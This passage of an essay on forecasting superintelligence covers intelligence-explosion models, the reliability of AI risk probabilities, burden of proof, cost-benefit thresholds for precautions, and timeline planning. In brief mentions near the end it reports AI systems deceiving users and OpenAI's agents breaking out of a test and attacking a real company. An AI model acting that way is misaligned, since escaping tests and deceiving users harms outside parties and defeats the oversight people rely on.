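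However, an explosion can happen even if ideas get harder to find. In the model that Chan and colleagues used, progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubles every year and software quality triples, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. On an index that adds the same number of points each time quality triples, each point would then take twice as much research effort as it did the year before, yet fully automated research would still lead to an explosion. If quality rose by only 50% a year while effort doubled, r would be about 0.6 and progress would fade. Both sides should therefore expect the effort per point to rise, and their dispute is about how fast.

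The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also quotes, thinks AI research resembles mathematics in that its results are easy to check, it rewards persistence, and AI can connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He expects AI to become superhuman at AI research as suddenly as it did at mathematics. The comparison fits the parts of AI research where a model either scores higher on a test or doesn't. It fits less well with the two rejected papers described earlier, whose AI authors could run hundreds of experiments but chose badly among them.

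The work still left to people could also limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI made 90% of a research project instantaneous and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. Without that wait, sessions would take about a fifth as long, which gives companies a strong reason to remove people from the process.

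Even if Thorstad and Naam are right, superintelligence could still arrive without an intelligence explosion. Naam expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology in history. The argument over acceleration is mostly about how soon and how suddenly superintelligence might come, so someone convinced by the case for diminishing returns should move their dates back a good deal but make a much smaller cut to their estimate of the chance that it ever arrives.

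### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities like these. *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) is about the chance that AI causes human extinction, but most of their argument also applies to superintelligence. They say a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways: from past cases, as insurers do; by calculating from a well-tested theory, as physicists can; or, lacking both, by judgment.

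Past cases are a weak guide because nobody has built a superintelligence, and Davidson's result changes greatly with the technologies he compares AGI to. We have no well-tested theory either, since estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold for an intelligence explosion. Forecasts therefore rest on judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no good way to tell whose judgment to trust. A weather forecaster makes hundreds of predictions a year, and we can check how often it rained when she said 30%, but someone who predicts a unique event decades away has no such record. In one tournament on the risks of the coming century, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

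They add that a government restricting people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a stranger's hunch isn't one. This demand is fair, and a scientist's fame doesn't make their estimate of 30% a better reason.

Karnofsky agrees that no established field of experts studies these questions and that the people who discuss them are too few and too alike. But he argues against waiting for a consensus, which might take decades to form. If greenhouse gas emissions had started rising only recently and there were no climate scientists, he says, it would still be a bad idea to wait for universities to train some. He also thinks that taking a claim seriously is the best way to get it criticized. He and his colleagues published long reports and paid outside experts to review them partly to find out whether they were wrong.

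Another reply is that people who reject probability estimates often still make decisions that depend on them. A government that spends nothing on preparing for superintelligence is acting as if the probability were low or preparation were useless, and that judgment is no better tested than the forecasts. Rough ranges can be useful even when precise figures aren't. The evidence in this section gives little support to putting the chance of superintelligence this century at one in a million or at 99.9%, but it doesn't show whether 10% or 80% is closer to the truth.

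Narayanan gives some weight to rapid self-improvement. In a July talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that his and Kapoor's view of AI as an ordinary technology holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He doesn't give a probability for such a break, but anyone who uses his view to plan for the next ten years needs at least a rough estimate.

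### What would change the estimates

An observation changes a probability a lot only if the competing views predict different results. Another record score in mathematics would change it little, because both Cotra and Naam expect one. A second investigation at Anthropic in late 2027 would be more informative. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion within the next few years a 10% chance. She thinks there is a 70% chance that investigators would find the pace had doubled again if an explosion were coming, but only a 10% chance if it weren't. Her estimate should rise to about 44% if they find that the pace has doubled again, and fall to just under 4% if they don't.

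The same investigation at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would show whether Anthropic is unusual. It would be most useful if the companies let the investigators publish their evidence, because outsiders now have to decide how far to trust METR as well as how to interpret its results. METR or another group would also need a set of tasks that take people weeks, so that time horizons could measure the best models again.

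The most direct test of diminishing returns would be to hold computing power fixed while AI did more and more of the research. If software kept improving faster and faster, the estimates of r above 1 would look right and Naam's would look too low. If progress slowed after the easy improvements ran out, people who expect superintelligence within a year or two would have to change their forecasts to later dates.

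Research judgment is easier to test. Kirgis and colleagues could have a newer model write papers on another set of unpublished questions, then mix them with human papers without telling reviewers which were which. If reviewers accepted the AI's papers as often as the human ones, that would remove the best remaining evidence that AI can't direct its own research. If they kept rejecting them even as models got better at mathematics, that would suggest that skill at problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over to the rest of science.

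## How much probability is enough, and who must make the case

People can decide what to do about superintelligence without agreeing on whether the chance of it this century is 10% or 80%. A 10% chance is more than enough to justify some measures, and even 80% may be too low to justify others. Arguments about this often shift to who has the burden of proof, a phrase with three easily confused meanings.

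### Three burdens of proof

In ordinary conversation, anyone who makes a claim should be ready to give reasons for it, whether the claim is that superintelligence is coming or that it never will come. Someone who says only that she isn't convinced has claimed much less, so she has less to explain.

"Burden of proof" can also mean that an improbable claim needs strong evidence. If a friend says she saw a dog in the park, we believe her, but if she says she saw a tiger, we ask for a photograph. People can agree on this and still disagree about which claims are improbable, because they start from different priors, as Karnofsky's critics do. Some think a machine that greatly exceeds every human would be a break with all of history, while others think it would be a strange coincidence if progress stopped just above the human level.

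In morality and law, the phrase also means that people who want to do something that could harm others must justify it. A drug company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it, and a prosecutor has to prove a defendant guilty before a court sends him to prison. Both sides of the debate about superintelligence want to do something that could harm others. A company that builds a superintelligence exposes everybody to a risk, while a government that stops the company restricts its freedom and may deprive the public of great benefits.

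In much of the debate, people answer a question about one burden, such as providing evidence, with a point about another, such as justifying a risk. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, a post on the blog From the New World, is about evidence. It argues that every earlier scientific and industrial revolution ran into diminishing returns long before producing anything like superintelligence, and that people who expect AI to be different need evidence against that pattern. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, is more concerned with justifying a risk. It argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable.

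These two positions could both be right, because the evidence for a disaster could be weak while the companies' reasons for risking one are even weaker. A builder can't justify opening a bridge to traffic by saying that nobody has proved it will collapse. But a failure to prove that superintelligence would be safe doesn't show that it would be dangerous, or that anyone can build it.

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) doubts that either side will ever produce a decisive argument. He contrasts the debate with time dilation, the strange fact that moving clocks run slow, which physicists accepted quickly because they could not explain their observations without it. Nothing comparable forces people to change their minds about superintelligence, so most keep their initial intuition or adopt their friends' opinion. He thinks this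 is due more to the difficulty of the problem than to the quality of the people working on it.

### How the cost of a mistake affects the evidence needed

Without decisive evidence, people must decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. No scientist completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. A mistake about the drug could kill people, so we should require much more confidence about the drug than about the buckles. Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk.

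Simple decision theory can turn the idea into a number. Let *a* be the harm done by wrongly accepting a hypothesis and *r* the harm done by wrongly rejecting it. Accepting it does less harm on average if our credence in it is higher than:

a / (a + r)

If wrongly declaring a drug safe would be 999 times as bad as wrongly throwing it away, we should be at least 99.9% confident that it is safe before declaring it so. If wrongly accepting a batch of buckles would be only as bad as wrongly rejecting it, we can accept the batch once we are more than 50% confident that it is good.

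Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought in those terms at all. Six years later the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her they would have stopped if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. It isn't clear that anyone had calculated such a figure.

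One objection is that scientists can avoid these value judgments by reporting probabilities and letting other people decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has still accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports 90%, and could be wrong about that. The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Isaac Levi were not persuaded. Levi thought that deciding what to believe is different from deciding how to act, and that only decisions about action depend on how much we care about their consequences.

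Forecasters of superintelligence can usually follow Jeffrey's advice and report a probability, which governments with different priorities can all use. Rudner's argument matters most when someone has to answer yes or no. Anthropic, for example, has to decide whether its research has reached what its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. The evidence is ambiguous, so a reasonable answer depends partly on whether wrongly saying yes would be worse than wrongly saying no.

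How harmful a mistake would be affects how much evidence we should ask for, but not how probable the claim is. Someone who is terrified of superintelligence has no more reason to expect it than anyone else, though she may have more reason to take precautions.

### When preparation is worth its cost

The modest argument for planning needs a probability that isn't negligible. A simple rule shows what "negligible" means for a particular measure. The measure is worth taking if:

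p × e × L > C

Here p is the probability that superintelligence arrives within the period the plan covers, and L is the average loss if it arrives and nobody has prepared, counting the cases where it does no harm. The share of that loss the measure would avert is e, and C is the measure's cost, including any benefits people give up because of it.

Suppose a programme of research and emergency planning costs 1 unit, which might be a billion dollars. Suppose also that superintelligence would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and that the programme would avert a tenth of it. The programme then saves 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units if superintelligence arrives and nothing if it doesn't, so its expected benefit exceeds its cost if p, the probability of arrival, is above 1%.

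Stronger measures avert more of the loss, but their costs usually rise faster than the benefit. The invented figures below show how this affects the threshold, with L kept at 1,000.

| Measure | Cost (C) | Share of loss averted (e) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI companies | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5% |
| Research and emergency plans | 1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Binding limits on AI development | 30 | 0.3 | 10% |
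| Prohibition | 200 | 0.5 | 40% |

On these figures, someone who gives superintelligence a 5% chance should support monitoring, research and emergency plans, but not binding limits or a prohibition. Her position is consistent, and people who want a prohibition can't fairly accuse her of ignoring the problem.

A measure can also pass its threshold without being the best choice. Replacing the binding limits with a prohibition would cost a government another 170 units and avert another 20% of the loss, which is 200 units if superintelligence arrives. The change would be worthwhile only if p were above 85%.

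The thresholds depend on L and e as much as on C. If the loss were 10,000 units, a probability of only 4% would be enough to justify a prohibition. People may therefore agree on how likely superintelligence is to arrive but disagree about banning it, because they disagree about how bad it would be or whether a ban would work.

Scher and colleagues propose a ban in which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. That limit is about a quarter of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. Anyone with more than 16 high-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also prohibit some research, and it might last for decades.

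Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would mean losing some benefits of AI, harming industry and financial markets, and running some risk of helping authoritarian governments. They think the danger justifies these drawbacks. They point out that governments already impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a good argument for giving up a lot to reduce a 10% risk of extinction. It doesn't show that the agreement would reduce the risk enough, and they admit that new methods of developing AI could make the agreement less effective.

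Nielsen objects to talking about a single "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on what people choose to do. He has heard people at AI companies use the phrase as if their own decisions made no difference. The rule avoids this problem as long as p and L describe what would happen without the measure, and e includes every way the measure could change that.

### Fermi's 10%

In December 1938 the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent on the nuclear chain reaction that he had obtained several years earlier, because he had not found an element that would sustain one. A few weeks later he learned that German chemists had split uranium. He realized that the process might release neutrons, which could split more uranium, and he cancelled his letter.

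In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls asking Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to tell Enrico Fermi that they should keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret from Germany. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why. Fermi said the possibility was remote, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

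Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi took it to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. In Rudner's terms, Fermi was more worried about wrongly accepting the hypothesis and Szilard about wrongly rejecting it.

The story comes from Szilard's recollections, which his widow helped to edit for publication after his death. He may have embellished the dialogue, but the experiments that followed are well documented. Szilard needed a gram of radium. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that the experiment would work, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy one and rented the radium. He and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon, on 3 March 1939. According to *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Department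 of Energy's OSTI, Fermi's group and a French team also found them, about two for each neutron absorbed.

A 10% chance was easily enough to justify a $2,000 experiment. Secrecy was a greater sacrifice because scientists depend on reading one another's results, and the physicists couldn't agree on it even when they had much better evidence. Fermi still opposed it after the experiment detected the neutrons. He agreed to wait when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, but changed his mind once the French team published, and the head of Columbia's physics department eventually decided to publish everything.

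Yudkowsky and Soares retell the exchange in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of their book about superintelligence. It illustrates well why 10% can be a lot, but the comparison has limits. Fermi's 10% was a guess, much like today's forecasts of superintelligence, but he and Szilard could replace it with a measurement within weeks because they knew what to count and roughly how many neutrons a chain reaction needed. No short experiment could tell us whether superintelligence is achievable.

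We also remember this conversation because the remote possibility came true. If Fermi's estimates were accurate, about nine out of ten things he gave a 10% chance never happened, and people don't tell stories about those. The precautions also had a downside that Szilard didn't foresee. His warnings about a German bomb helped start the American project that built the atomic bomb, while Germany never came close to building one.

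### The asteroid that reached 3%

Planetary defence, the effort to protect Earth from asteroids, has an agreed list of what to do at each probability, which the debate about superintelligence lacks. Space agencies recommended the thresholds in 2017, and NASA has used them in training exercises. If an asteroid more than 10 metres across has over a 1% chance of hitting Earth, astronomers issue an international warning. If an asteroid with the same chance of impact is more than 50 metres across and would hit within 50 years, space agencies start to plan missions that could deflect it. Governments begin to plan preparations on the ground when the chance passes 10%, the object is over 20 metres across and the impact is within 20 years.

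A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and the first calculations gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. By 29 January 2025 the chance had risen to 1.3%, above the warning threshold. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) then issued its first formal warning about any asteroid, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). IAWN estimated that the object was 40 to 90 metres across and could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific across Africa to South Asia. IAWN added that the probability might rise to a couple of tens of percent by April, but would more likely fall below 1%.

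The United Nations passed the warning on to its member states and astronomers kept watching, but nobody evacuated. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that at least 63 observatories and other facilities published more than 500 observations. The space agencies' mission-planning group, SMPAG, met within two days of the warning and decided to follow the asteroid closely, but thought it premature to recommend specific missions. At a meeting in Vienna on 4 February, IAWN agreed to send another notice if the probability of impact passed 10%, the level for planning on the ground (IAWN, 2025).

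The probability of an Earth impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Five days later it was 0.004%, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) called off the alert. The asteroid still seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Moon until the James Webb Space Telescope observed it again in February 2026. Those observations cut the chance from 4.3% to zero, according to Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals*. They also rule out an impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years, according to Farnocchia (2026), *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*.

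We should expect good measurements to make a probability rise and then collapse, even though this can look like a mistake. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere on a line 100 Earth-widths long that includes Earth. The chance of an impact is about 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. The next observations shorten the line again, and this time Earth is probably no longer on it, which would drop the chance to almost zero.

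The response was cheap, well matched to the risk and justified even though the asteroid will miss. The big difference from superintelligence is that astronomers could measure the probability. Three centres independently calculated the initial chance from observed positions and the laws of motion, and their answers were within 20% of one another. AI researchers can't do anything similar. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would turn out extremely badly, so most respondents put the chance lower.

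Unlike an asteroid, AI companies can also speed up or slow down in response to a forecast. And superintelligence might do enormous good, whereas nobody would benefit if 2024 YR4 hit a city. A government could still copy the astronomers by agreeing in advance which measures to take and when. Because it has no trustworthy probability, it would have to base them on something it can observe, such as how much AI research goes on without human supervision.

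### When possibilities prove too much

A weakness of the threshold rule is that anyone can get the answer they want by making L large enough. This problem is called Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment that Yudkowsky invented. Bostrom later turned it into a short dialogue, in which a mugger with no weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a much larger sum tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger keeps increasing the reward until even Pascal's tiny credence, multiplied by the reward, is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal follows the rule, he then has to hand over the wallet.

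People could argue for planning in the same way. If superintelligence might decide the fate of 10^30 future people, a measure with one chance in 10^20 of saving them would save ten billion lives on average. By that reasoning, the measure would justify almost any sacrifice, and so would many other strange projects.

From the New World compares the case for worrying about AI to Pascal's wager about God and objects to the common habit of giving any imaginable disaster at least a 1% chance. Twenty coin tosses will all come up heads less than once in a million tries, and forty less than once in a trillion, so very small probabilities can be reasonable. This is correct, and a good reply to anyone who says 1% only because lower numbers feel arrogant. But coin tosses are independent, and we know the odds of each one. Anyone who gives superintelligence a one-in-a-trillion chance needs an equally good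 argument, and the evidence so far doesn't provide one.

One way to check for a Pascal's mugging is to count only people who are alive today. Suppose there is a 1% chance that superintelligence will kill all eight billion people, and a measure would reduce that chance by a thousandth of its value. The measure would save 80,000 lives on average, which could justify a substantial programme without counting future generations. A donor who gives a few dollars to prevent extinction may still be relying on a tiny chance that those dollars make any difference, even if the danger itself is fairly likely.

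Some people try to avoid probabilities altogether by appealing to a strong precautionary principle, under which nobody should do anything that could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the catastrophe is. The philosopher Neil Manson showed that this principle undermines itself, because the remedy could also cause a catastrophe. For instance, a worldwide ban on superintelligence might lead to a war over a secret data center, so the principle would forbid the ban as well as building a superintelligence.

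The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005), saying that strong precaution is paralysing because every option carries risks and people notice only some of them. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until it is certainly safe protects patients from its side effects, but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. Sunstein still supports extra caution about catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also count the costs and dangers of the precautions.

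### Testing a possibility

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested tests for deciding which possibilities deserve attention when nobody can give them a probability. One is to look for an opposite effect that is just as plausible. A new bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to a nuclear war through events nobody can foresee, but it might also prevent one. With no reason to think either is more likely, we should ignore both. Another is to ask whether the same disaster could just as easily happen if we did nothing.

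Superintelligence doesn't easily pass the test of opposite effects. Nielsen, who takes the danger very seriously, also expects medical and scientific advances at least as important as the polio vaccine. If all we knew were that superintelligence could destroy humanity or save it, the two possibilities would cancel out. People who want to restrict it therefore need specific reasons to expect harm, such as cases in which AI systems have already deceived their users or broken out of tests. People who want to hurry its development also need specific reasons to expect the benefits.

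Superintelligence does better on the test of whether the disaster could happen anyway. Humanity could die out without it, perhaps in a disaster that a superintelligence would have prevented. But our species has survived for at least 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, the odds of lasting that long would be about two in a billion. The natural risk is therefore probably far below 1% a century, although this estimate may be too low because only a species that survived can make it. Dangers people have created, such as engineered viruses, could be much greater, so they are the better reason to worry about doing without superintelligence.

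Hansson also lists features that make an unknown danger more worrying, one of which is novelty. When physicists asked whether a new particle accelerator might create matter that would swallow the Earth, they were reassured partly because cosmic rays with at least as much energy had always been hitting the planet. We have no comparable natural evidence about superintelligence. It would also have no obvious limits in space or time, since software can spread around the world and last indefinitely, and it would interfere with complicated systems such as economies and governments. An asteroid like 2024 YR4 is much less worrying in these respects, because its worst damage would reach only about 50 kilometres from the impact.

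These features are a good reason to study superintelligence even without a reliable probability. They aren't enough to decide whether to delay it, because a delay could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by ten years would result in 60 million deaths that it would have prevented, equal to 0.75% of the people alive now. Counting only people alive now, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of superintelligence killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

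Someone who puts that chance at 0.5% should reject the delay, because even removing the whole risk would not make up for the lives lost. If they put it at 10%, they should accept the delay if it would remove at least a thirteenth of the risk. The probability that superintelligence will arrive doesn't affect this comparison, because it can neither kill nor save anyone unless it arrives. That probability does matter for the other burdens of a delay, such as inspections and abandoned research, which people would bear even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible.

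### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by Max Tegmark, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (as quoted by Scher and colleagues) and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

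The statement would put the burden of proof on developers. At present, a company can try to build a superintelligence unless a government finds a reason to stop it. Under the statement, nobody could try until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public wanted it. The signatories' best argument is that a dangerous superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including billions of people who never agreed to it and cannot opt out.

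Critics reply that developers could never meet this burden, because scientists can't test a machine that nobody is allowed to build, and they rarely reach a consensus even about things they can test. A temporary prohibition could therefore become permanent, and people would lose the benefits without ever deciding to give them up. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, debated Tegmark soon after the statement came out. He argued that "superintelligence" is too vague a term for a law, and that a ban would also catch useful systems.

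Supporters can answer that scientists could learn a lot from weaker systems, just as drug companies test a drug on animals before giving it to people. But a drug that is safe for mice can still harm people, and a method that controls today's AI might fail on a far more capable system. The critics also have a burden of proof, because they want the public to accept a risk. Pointing out that nobody can prove the machine safe does little to help their case.

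If Nielsen is right that neither side can produce a decisive argument, whichever side has to convince everyone will lose. Requiring developers to win consensus before they build would then amount to a ban, and requiring critics to prove danger first would let developers go ahead. As a middle standard, governments could require a developer to convince an independent regulator before each large increase in capability, with the regulator asking for stronger evidence as the possible harm grew. The developer would still have to make the case, but could succeed.

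## Planning without a date

Nobody can predict when the next big earthquake will hit San Francisco, but the city still makes builders design for one. Engineers don't need a date, because geologists can estimate how likely a big earthquake is during a building's life. People can plan for superintelligence in much the same way, except that they have to estimate the probabilities by judgment instead of from a long record of earlier cases.

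### A range instead of a year

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should stop choosing between early and late dates for advanced AI and spread their credence over several decades. Well-informed people disagree widely about the date, so someone who settles on a few particular years has to assume that nearly everyone who disagrees sees things less clearly. The experts' own forecasts usually cover a wide range of dates too.

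Ord forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years. He therefore gives it about a 10% chance of arriving before 2029 and a 10% chance of taking more than a century, if it arrives at all.

Daniel Kokotajlo is known for early forecasts because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. He forecasts when AI will at least match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a little short of superintelligence. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050.

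No single year sums up a forecast like that. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he sees a 73% chance that it will pass without such AI. If he gave his median as "four years", most people would think he meant three to five, although he sees a 10% chance that it will take less than one year and a 10% chance that it will take more than 25. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later ones. A government that prepared only for the next term, the most likely of these, would have about a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

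Many arguments about dates may be less serious than they sound. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says it will more probably take ten or twenty. Both could assign the same probabilities to the same dates, and Ord believes both statements.

He also answers people who think terms like AGI are too vague to plan around. Hikers who climb a mountain into a cloud can't say exactly when they entered it, but they still know to rope together beforehand. The word "cloud" is more useful to them while they are planning the route than when they are in the mist, arguing about whether they have reached it.

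Disagreement among experts is a good reason to give a wide range of dates, but it doesn't show that the range is in the right place. If the few people who study these questions all share a mistake, as Sempere fears, combining their forecasts won't remove it. Ord's long tail allows for some of this error.

### What a delay costs

Ord thinks policymakers often make two mistakes when they hear how uncertain the date is. One is to choose whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano next to his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as usual because the experts also think it may well not erupt. The other is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. Ord expects it to last until transformative AI is almost here, when governments will have time only for hasty and blunt measures.

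Ord's figures show how waiting raises the chance of being too late. Suppose a government wants to train a body of expert inspectors, which will take five years. If it starts now, in 2026, the inspectors will be ready in 2031, and Ord gives about a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive by then. If it waits five years, they will be ready in 2036. Ord's probability reaches 50% in 2038, so if the extra 30 percentage points are spread evenly over the seven years after 2031, the chance that the inspectors will be too late rises to about 41%.

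The same method works for quicker measures and shorter delays. The figures below assume that the probability rises evenly between the dates Ord gives.

| Time the measure takes | Start now | Start in two years | Start in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3% late | 10% late | 24% late |
| Five years | 20% late | 29% late | 41% late |

On Ord's figures, five years without transformative AI wouldn't show that a government has plenty of time. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2031, the chance that it will arrive in the following five years is about 21 points out of the remaining 80, or 27%. A five-year programme started in 2031 would therefore be more likely to come too late than one started today.

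Kokotajlo forecasts a different milestone, but he puts more than half of the probability before 2031. By his forecast, a measure that takes five years will probably be late, even if work on it starts today. Someone who agrees with him should put more effort into measures that take a year or less.

### When waiting is better

Waiting can still be the right choice. The inspectors have an 80% chance of being ready in time if they start training now, compared with about 59% if they start in five years. Waiting therefore makes sense if five years of learning would make the programme more than about 36% better (0.80 / 0.59 ≈ 1.36). This calculation ignores any money saved by cancelling a programme that turns out to be unnecessary, which is another reason to delay expensive measures.

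A third is a lot for a general skill such as testing computer security, which people have practised for decades, but it may be very little for a measure that depends on how the technology works. In 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that some safety researchers were trying to work out how a program that learns from rewards could pursue goals about the world and not just the reward signal. The leading systems are now language models, which developers first train to predict text, and much of the earlier research doesn't apply to them directly. Detailed inspection rules written in 2026 might not apply directly to a machine that arrives in 2040 either.

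Waiting is also better when important information will arrive soon. A government considering strict limits on AI research could reasonably spend a year finding out whether the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is continuing. On Ord's figures, a one-year delay adds only three or four percentage points to the chance of being late.

But people can easily say they will act later and then never do it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky recalls that people who planned to give money to his organization "next year" were often still planning to give it "next year" when that year came. He advises anyone who intends to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing down their best plan, however bad, and to publish it. A government could similarly set a date on which it must review its decision to wait.

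### Will anyone sound the alarm?

Many people who want to wait assume that they will know when the time has come. Yudkowsky answers them in the title of his essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence." He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks the students wanted to look calm and mistook one another's calm for a sign that nothing was wrong.

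He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. He predicted that no such alarm would come before AGI itself, because people can always explain away an achievement. When machines mastered chess, for example, people decided that it was easier for machines than they had thought.

Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel where most of the AI experts agreed that AGI was very far off. When he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years, there was a silence before two of them gave hesitant answers. He concluded that if they couldn't say what was impossible in two years, they had little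 basis for confidence about the next few decades.

The aviation example is less useful than it looks, because people also said flight was decades away when it really was. Yudkowsky accepts this and argues that an expert who can't see how to build something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty, so that feeling is weak evidence about the date.

Yudkowsky's prediction that there would be no agreement has held up well so far. He expected sceptics to go on objecting that AI couldn't write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI now does both, though its papers aren't yet good, and people disagree as much as ever. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked a real company, Ng attributed it to engineering problems, while others took it as a warning. Yudkowsky's explanation for the disagreement, that people are afraid of looking foolish, fits 2026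 less well, because the heads of large companies now announce that superintelligence is near and tens of thousands of people have signed a public call to prohibit it.

Grace (2021), who runs surveys of AI researchers, replied that people rarely get an alarm of this kind for any danger, including fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. She thinks groups usually respond to danger gradually. For example, someone asks whether anybody else can smell smoke, another person goes to look, and concern grows or fades as they compare impressions.

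Societies have dealt with some serious risks in this way. A few scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer and investigated it. After the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976, several countries restricted the chemicals responsible. Concern about experiments that combine DNA from different organisms also started with a few biologists and grew until the field held a safety conference at Asilomar in California. Grace therefore doesn't think the lack of an alarm is a reason to rush to act. She would rather people looked at the evidence and allowed for how embarrassment makes groups too relaxed.

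Her account is closer to how people behave, but concern that builds gradually can take years to lead to action. Chemists first warned in 1974 that certain chemicals could damage the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased them out, 13 years later, in 1987. On Ord's forecast, there is slightly more than an even chance that transformative AI will arrive in less time than that.

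The first International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, AI may improve too quickly for them to protect people in time. To ease the dilemma, the report suggests that governments and companies decide in advance which precautions to take when particular evidence appears, or require developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it.

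### Deciding now to act later

The best idea in Grace's essay is that people create fire alarms and agree in advance on what everyone should do when one rings. Someone who isn't worried about a little smoke can still promise to leave if the alarm goes off, and the promise makes leaving less embarrassing. Companies and governments can make similar promises about AI by naming a measurable capability and saying what they will do when a system reaches it. The thresholds for asteroids work this way.

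Such commitments don't depend on a date. They should also appeal to people who disagree about dates, because someone who thinks dangerous AI is fifty years away expects the promise to require almost nothing of them until then.

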